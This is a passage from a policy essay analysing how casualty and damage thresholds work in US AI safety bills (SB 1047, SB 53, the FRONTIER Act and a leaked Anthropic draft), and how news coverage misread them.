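Cimino also said that the threshold would not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools. The point about liability is an important difference from SB 3444. If 60 people died, Anthropic's draft would not stop their families from suing.

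The second part is harder to assess. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls in place, so Commerce might still be able to do what it did in June without showing a risk to any particular number of people. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Hashim thinks the draft would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now.

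The draft was also narrower than Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal power to stop or discourage the release of any model with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The summary has no casualty figure and does not require the risk to be imminent. It also proposes penalties that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

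Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay the same day. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wrote that the release of models that did not meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety." Under such a rule, the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas the October draft requires the government to show that the model is dangerous enough. When the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with a new model, the developer loses under Amodei's rule and wins under the draft. This difference would remain even if Congress cut the casualty figure from 50 to five.

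The June proposal also included safeguards against misuse of the blocking power, so the court hearing was not a change of principle. But the company had also wanted governments and industry to set standards for evaluators. In the draft, evaluators certify themselves and Commerce can't set standards for them. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That could leave Commerce with little evidence to show the judge.

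### Which state laws the draft would displace

Anthropic's draft would override state laws, including SB 53, on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, but leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

If the draft uses the same definition for both purposes, lowering the figure would let Commerce act on more dangers and bar states from acting on them. Suppose a model threatens 30 people. With a figure of 50, the danger would not count as catastrophic, so Commerce couldn't use its new power, but a state might still be able to act. With a figure of 20, Commerce could ask a judge to block the model, but the state could not act. Whether the public would be safer with the lower figure depends on whether Commerce would act and could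 prove its case.

In June, Anthropic held that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework. Critics don't think the draft meets that condition. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress displaces many state safety laws, the federal rules must at least be able to change over time. Cimino replied that the company would rewrite this part to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down.

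### SB 53's override of local rules

SB 53 also has a smaller override, which displaces rules that cities, counties and other local bodies have adopted since January 2025 specifically to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The severity threshold therefore determines what companies' plans must cover and also limits what local governments in California can regulate.

Suppose San Francisco requires AI labs in the city to install an emergency shutdown system for any model that could injure more than 20 people in one of the ways SB 53 lists. SB 53 probably overrides the ordinance for dangers to more than 50 people, but the city can argue that its rule still applies to dangers that would hurt between 21 and 50. If the state cut its figure to 20, the city would lose that argument. Developers would have to cover the smaller dangers in their written frameworks, but they could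 choose their own safeguards, so the city's residents might lose the protection of a mandatory shutdown system.

Lowering SB 53's figure would at least bring some new state duty to replace the local one, whereas SB 3444's shield would have taken away victims' claims without giving them anything similar. A legislature that wants to lower SB 53's figure without weakening cities' power to regulate could define the override separately or let cities set stricter rules than the state's.

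### The Great American AI Act uses no figure

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its override works differently from SB 53's. The June text, as Bullock quotes it, would displace for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The clause has no severity figure, and it exempts both generally applicable laws and rules about what happens after a model is deployed.

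The draft would therefore have displaced the same state laws whatever casualty figure it used elsewhere. The override could also reach laws that have nothing to do with mass casualties. For example, Bullock thinks it would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI systems in order to make illegal deepfakes. States probably couldn't avoid this by wording their laws carefully. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate.

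In return, the June draft proposed federal duties stronger than SB 53's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that large developers would have needed an audit by a licensed auditor every six months and could have owed up to $1 million per violation per day. A month-long violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Bullock considered these duties the best federal proposal so far but opposed the draft as written because its override was too broad.

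Bullock would accept an override limited to the kinds of state law that the federal rules replace, such as those on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Congress could write one using SB 53's definition of those risks, with its figure of 50 people. Texas could then keep its deepfake law. But if a later Congress lowered the figure to ten so that developers had to plan for smaller disasters, it would also stop states from writing their own rules for those disasters, unless it gave the override a separate figure.

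## How debate over the numbers confused the duties

A casualty figure can limit what a company writes in a safety plan, when a court may block a model, or which victims lose the right to sue. Anyone who quotes the figure without the clause leaves out most of what the law does. Four questions help to check a claim about a severity threshold:

1. Which clause does the claim concern?
2. Does that clause need actual harm, or only a risk of it?
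3. What follows when the clause applies, and who enforces it?
4. Would a lower figure help or hurt what the speaker wants?

Suppose a city requires hotels to write a plan for any emergency that could injure more than ten guests, and a columnist complains that the city tolerates ten injured guests per hotel. The rule applies before anyone is hurt. A hotel without a plan pays a fine to the city, and a guest who falls down a broken staircase can still sue. The columnist has misread the rule but is right to want a lower figure, because hotels would then have to plan for smaller emergencies.

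Misreadings of SB 1047, SB 53 and Anthropic's draft bill are easy to find, but a few examples picked because they are instructive can't show how common the confusion was. To measure that, someone would have to check a random sample of the coverage against the bills.

### Vox and the $500 million

In 2024, Vox's *The AI safety bill Big Tech hates has passed the California legislature* explained that SB 1047 required companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model to take safety measures. Otherwise, the article said, they would be "liable if their AI system leads to" mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The word "otherwise" ties liability to a company's failure to take those measures, so Vox did not claim that a careful developer would have to pay for every large accident.

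In an online discussion, someone who had read the bill questioned the article, concluding from the penalty clause that liability had no $500 million minimum. The clause, section 22606, applied to a violation that caused any death or bodily harm. Another participant, who had read the bill three or four times, replied that the first had overlooked the words "for a violation of this chapter". This participant thought the state could sue if a developer's model caused more than $500 million in harm, or if the developer broke the bill's transparency and accountability rules.

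The first reader then clarified that the bill required reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and a developer could fail to take that care without causing a disaster. If a self-driving car killed one person and its maker had a much worse safety protocol than its competitors, the state might be able to seek 10% of the cost of the computing power, even though one death is far below critical harm. The second participant replied that the carelessness would still have to concern a danger on the $500 million scale, and both said they might be wrong.

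The California Legislature's enrolled bill, the text both houses passed, settles most of this. The second participant was right that the Attorney General could sue only over a violation. But no clause made it a violation simply to have developed a model that caused $500 million in harm, so the first of the two situations isn't in the bill. The first reader was right that the penalty clause had no $500 million minimum.

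Under the text, a court could find that a developer had failed to guard against a disaster before one happened. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent their models from "posing unreasonable risks" of critical harm, and a model can pose a risk without hurting anyone. The Attorney General could also ask for a court order, which would be of little use if a violation began only after the disaster.

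The self-driving car is a harder case. Assume that its model cost enough to train for the bill to apply. If the maker failed to test whether the model could help with a cyberattack, and the car then killed a pedestrian because it misread a shadow, the penalty would not apply, because the failure to test did not cause the death. But suppose the maker never checked whether the model obeys a command to stop. That fault could plausibly cause mass casualties across a whole fleet, but here it kills one pedestrian. The violation caused a death, which is all the penalty clause requires. The maker's lawyers would argue that the legislature wrote the duty to prevent mass casualties, and that a single crash is a different kind of harm. Courts sometimes limit negligence claims in a similar way, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so no judge will decide whether that limit would have applied here.

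The second participant also confused damages with penalties, suggesting that the state could seek damages before any critical harm only under well-defined conditions. Those conditions, an injury or an imminent threat, applied to the civil penalty. The bill listed monetary damages separately, without those conditions, and did not explain whose losses they would cover. The difference would have mattered to the pedestrian's family, because penalties would have gone to the state's Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund.

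Someone who read the Vox article and wanted developers to pay for more accidents might have campaigned to cut the $500 million threshold to $100 million. Developers would then have had to guard against smaller disasters, which may be worthwhile. But the penalty clause would not have changed, since it already applied to a single injury.

### "If" and "only if" in the fight over SB 1047

Supporters of the bill also described catastrophe as the point at which lawsuits begin. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that a company could be sued if it failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused catastrophic harm. He added that this was presumably possible already. His statement about when a company could be sued is true, and so is the sentence in Vox if read carefully. But both describe only one situation in which a developer could be sued and leave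 out smaller accidents that could also lead to a suit, so a reader can easily take "if" to mean "only if".

Mowshowitz wrote something close to "only if" in a guide that supported the bill. In the guide's shortest summary, he wrote that the Attorney General can fine a developer whose violation "causes or materially enables critical harms", and that otherwise "there's only injunctive relief", meaning court orders. Under that reading, a developer whose carelessness led to three deaths in a hospital would face no penalty, but under the bill it could have owed up to 10% of its computing costs. He stated the rule correctly in the guide's list of the August amendments: "Civil penalties require either actual harm or imminent risk." Mowshowitz had read the whole bill and quoted much of it, so he probably made the mistake by compressing a complicated clause into one line.

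Some other accounts didn't mention that liability required a violation. DailyAI's *Proposed California bills could be disastrous for AI development* reported that developers "will be liable if their models are used to cause" critical harm. In Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024), a critic described the bill as making developers "legally liable for major crimes" that other people commit with their models. On either description, a developer could take every sensible precaution and still be liable for a terrorist attack. But the bill's duties mostly required reasonable care. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk came closest to what these writers described, since it didn't mention care, but it still depended on the risk at the time of release.

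The critic in Pirate Wires had reason to worry, because a careless developer could have owed a penalty for harm that a criminal carried out. People can reasonably disagree about how much of someone else's crime a company should answer for. But the worry would have been just as strong with a threshold of $5 billion as with one of $500 million.

*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, warned instead that developers who failed to imagine every bad use of their models could face perjury charges. It cited an article by Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, about a hacker who uses a model like ChatGPT to attack a city's wastewater plant, and called the problem "misplaced criminal liability". But perjury is lying under oath, and the offence would have been a false certification to the state, so the hacker's attack would not itself have made the developer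 a criminal. The size of the disaster would not have mattered either, because a false certification can be a crime even when nobody is hurt. The legislature removed the perjury provision in August 2024, and anyone who repeated the warning after that was describing an older draft.

Some summaries described the duties accurately in a few sentences. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, attached the $500 million to a duty to take "reasonable care", and explained separately that the Attorney General could sue companies that did not comply. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* urged Newsom to judge the text rather than popular accounts of it, and its own summary described a duty of care in writing and following a safety protocol.

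A commentary from LawAI separated the duties most clearly, because its argument depended on the difference. It called SB 1047's rules reasonable and supported penalties for breaking them, but argued that AI companies should also be strictly liable for some of the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. There would be little reason to add strict liability if the bill already made developers pay for every disaster above $500 million.

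### What SB 53's figure measures

SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, so news coverage of it contained other errors. *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's summary for the news site CalMatters, defined catastrophic risk as a model that "demonstrates the ability" to cause death or injury to 50 or more people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The statute refers to a foreseeable and material risk, which depends on more than the model's ability.

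A model that can design a deadly toxin may pose little risk if its developer keeps it on an isolated computer that only four trusted employees can use. If the previous version of a model came very close to having this ability, the risk from the new version may well be foreseeable even though the developer has never tested for it. If the law worked as Johnson described, a company could avoid having a catastrophic risk, in the legal sense, by not running the test.

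Johnson's summary also leaves out the word "serious" before "injury", an omission that matters far more than the difference between "50 or more" and "more than 50". A fault that bruised 60 people would meet the summary's threshold but probably not the law's.

The 50-person figure determines which risks a company has to assess, and capability thresholds help the company assess them. The emphasis on ability is still understandable. In mid-2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments that would make developers publish capability thresholds and disclose when a model exceeded them. Developers also tend to measure what a model can do, because nobody has a good way to measure how many people it might kill.

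The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* made a smaller mistake. It reported that SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophic risk, and that the law defines this as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damages. That is the harm, not the risk of it. The mistake hardly matters in a sentence about the law's purpose, since a law against the risk does aim to prevent the harm. But it could lead a safety researcher to conclude wrongly that the law doesn't protect a warning about a model that hasn't hurt anyone.

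A legal explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum has a more consequential error. It uses "or" to join the 50-person figure to the other items in its list of catastrophic risks, which are help with weapons, cyberattacks or crimes without human intervention, and evasion of a developer's control. The statute requires harm above the figure that arises in one of those other ways. If either were enough, a model that stole $40 without human help would pose a catastrophic risk, and every safety framework would have to cover thefts that small. A company lawyer who relied on the list would think the law much stricter than it is, and would probably expect that lowering the figure from 50 people to 25 would make almost no difference.

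The same explainer describes the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act as having a "narrower liability standard" than SB 53. The New York bill counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in causing it, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced it. These conditions would have narrowed the harms the bill covered, but SB 53 has no liability standard, and the explainer's next sentence more accurately refers to "when risk triggers compliance". The explainer also lists New York's ban on risky releases under the heading "Strict Liability". The ban resembled strict liability in that it did not mention care, but a developer could break it without harming anyone.

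By contrast, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* attaches SB 53's figure to the right duty, which requires developers to manage, assess and mitigate the risk of their models killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It describes SB 1047 less carefully, as an attempt to impose liability on companies whose models caused serious harm. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* draws a similar contrast between the two bills. The contrast is broadly fair, because SB 1047 did allow suits for damages and much larger penalties, but it leaves out the plans, audits and reports that made up most of the bill.

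### Fifty deaths in the headlines

When Politico revealed Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026, some writers took its casualty threshold for the number of deaths the company would accept. Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, correctly quoted Politico's description that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold, and concluded from this that Anthropic's executives thought "it would be worth killing exactly 50 humans" to release a model. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) put the same idea in its headline.

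Suppose a law lets the police close a bridge only if a collapse is likely to kill more than 50 people. The law does not permit the bridge's owner to kill 50. If 40 people die because the owner ignored a crack, their families can still sue, and a prosecutor might bring charges. But if the law also forbids every other official to close the bridge, people who cross it every day have good reason to object, because nobody in government can act on a danger to 40 people until the bridge falls.

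Anthropic's draft partly has this second problem. It would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model, although the company says that export controls and other tools would remain. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) warns against reading the draft as proof that the government would have no other way to respond. So the accusation of "free kills" is wrong about what a company would owe after a death, but partly right that the draft could leave no federal agency able to block a model that poses smaller dangers.

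The word "free" would have suited Illinois's SB 3444 better, because that bill offered companies immunity. But the immunity covered only the largest disasters, so a company might still have had to pay for deaths below the threshold.

Truthdig's summary, below the headline, is more accurate because it refers to "projected deaths" before the government intervenes, which shows that the figure applies to a forecast. Tech Times UK makes a different mistake in its headline, which asks whether 50 people could "be put at risk" before the government can act. A model could put a million people at some small risk without being likely to hurt more than 50 of them. The article itself explains that the threshold concerns expected harm, "not simply the number of people exposed to a potential danger".

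Johnstone also divided $1 billion by 50 and concluded that Anthropic values a human life at $20 million. But serious injuries count too, so the same division would value a shattered leg at $20 million. Nor did Anthropic devise the figures. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Politico noted that the language mirrors California's laws.

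Other headlines got closer. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) shows that the figure concerns a threat and that the consequence is a shutdown. The headline omits serious injuries, but the article includes them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* also conveys that the deaths are a possibility, but says the whole bill "only kicks in" at the threshold, whereas under the draft, independent evaluators would assess developers periodically even if no model threatened anyone. Kyrylenko's headline, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026), gives the number but not its legal consequence, so a reader can't tell whether 50 is too high.

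TechSpot's headline mentioned the blocking power, the threat, the deaths and the serious injuries, but left out that the danger must be imminent and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) included the word "imminent" in a one-sentence summary.

The critics who wrote about acceptable deaths presumably want the government to step in sooner. A lower figure would serve that aim, so their demand makes sense even though they misunderstood the clause. But the mistake could lead them to ask for nothing more, and even with a figure of ten, the government would still have to prove an imminent danger to a judge. Hashim avoided this by criticising the draft's powers and procedures, and judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the rival bill in Congress. Both bills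 use 50 people and $1 billion, so the figures can't explain the difference in strength.

The mistakes in the coverage of all three bills fall into four groups, each of which could mislead a reader in a different way:

| Mistake | Example | What a reader might wrongly conclude | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a risk for actual harm | The New Republic on SB 53 | The law has nothing to cover until people are hurt | A safety framework must address foreseeable risks |
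| Taking a clause's scope for permission | Johnstone on Anthropic's draft | A company may cause up to 50 deaths | The figure limits a power to block models, and victims can still sue |
| Taking a penalty for compensation | The online discussion of SB 1047 | The state could seek damages only after an injury or an imminent threat | That condition applied to the penalty, which went to the state |
| Reading one bill's duties into another | Future of Privacy Forum on SB 53 and RAISE | SB 53 sets a broad standard of liability for harm | SB 53 requires plans and reports, and leaves liability to older law |

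### The worry that duties grow

Some arguments that seem to misread a bill are predictions about what will happen after it passes. In the comments under Mowshowitz's guide, readers discussed a worry they attributed to Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen, that regulators' duties would expand after SB 1047 became law. In reply, one commenter imagined Newsom seeing a misleading picture on X and ordering the Attorney General to shut down Grok, the AI model connected to that site. The Attorney General explains that the bill deals only with catastrophic harm. The commenter thought it would be "a real stretch" for a court to find that a picture had caused $500 million of damage.

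This is an accurate account of the bill. A misleading picture would also have to fall under one of the listed routes to harm or the catch-all for comparable harms, so even a very expensive political lie would probably not count. But Cowen and Ball could accept this and still worry, because they were concerned about what officials or legislators might do with the law in five years.

The final text of SB 1047 put some limits on such growth. A state agency could have changed the amount of computing power at which the bill applied, but not the $100 million minimum training cost or the definition of critical harm. The legislature would have had to pass another law to make the bill cover misleading pictures. SB 53 went further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions that determine which companies and models the law covers,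 but the final version leaves those changes to the legislature.

These limits restrain officials, but legislators can still attach an old definition to a new power. Anthropic's draft, for example, takes a figure that California chose for plans and reports and uses it to decide when the government may block a model. The draft pairs this stronger power with a demanding standard of proof, and it has not become law. Still, it shows that drafters can give a figure a new function without reconsidering the figure, which is close to what critics of SB 1047 feared.

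Some critics worry that a later law will reuse the figure for a different duty, and telling them that the present law requires only a plan doesn't answer that. A legislature can instead ask which clause might use the figure next, and state that its definition applies only "for the purposes of" the safety framework. A later bill would then have to set its own figure.

### People who changed their minds with the duties

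Ball is the most useful case because he opposed SB 1047 early and later thought SB 53 worth passing. One of his objections in 2024 concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member, quotes him as warning that SB 1047 would make illegal any future open model "at or near the frontier of performance". The final text partly addressed this by requiring a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, but the developer could still have been responsible for what other people did with modified copies.

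Transformer reported that by September 2025 he gave SB 53 about a 75% chance of becoming law. He doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". A month later, a newsletter from Project Liberty, a technology advocacy group, quoted him as calling SB 53 and New York's bill "technically sophisticated" about what developers can do.

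In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What's Up With the States?* (2025), published that August, he still complained about the number of state AI bills, with more than 1,000 introduced that year, and suggested that many of their authors mainly wanted to "do something about AI". So he was distinguishing between bills, partly because of what they required of developers, rather than simply becoming friendlier to state regulation.

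This only loosely supports the first part of the claim, that a threshold has to be judged with its duty. Neither of his remarks about SB 53 mentions the casualty figure, and "technically sophisticated" is praise for realistic drafting, which a liability law could also have. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 in other ways that might have mattered to him. For example, it regulated companies rather than models, which, according to Transformer, addressed one of the biggest criticisms of the earlier bill.

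Fei-Fei Li's change of position is easier to connect to the duties. She had objected that SB 1047 would punish developers for other people's misuse, and SB 53 dropped most of what she objected to. When Newsom signed SB 53, she and two other leaders of the state's working group on AI said in a joint statement, published by the Governor of California (2025), that it "moves us towards the transparency and ‘trust but verify’ policy principles" in their report. She also had an interest in welcoming a law based on her own group's advice, and we can't tell from a joint statement how enthusiastic each signatory was. Anthropic presented its endorsement of SB 53 as the result of lessons from SB 1047.

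Industry lobbyists mostly kept opposing the bills, but their reasons changed. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the Chamber of Progress attacked SB 1047 over liability and its effect on small companies. A year later, lobbyists complained that SB 53 raised problems of needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and they did so mostly in private, in Senator Wiener's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said some of these opponents were "just never going to be happy". Paperwork and trade secrets are still sensible things to argue about in a bill that mainly requires companies to write and publish documents, though he may be right about the opponents' motives.
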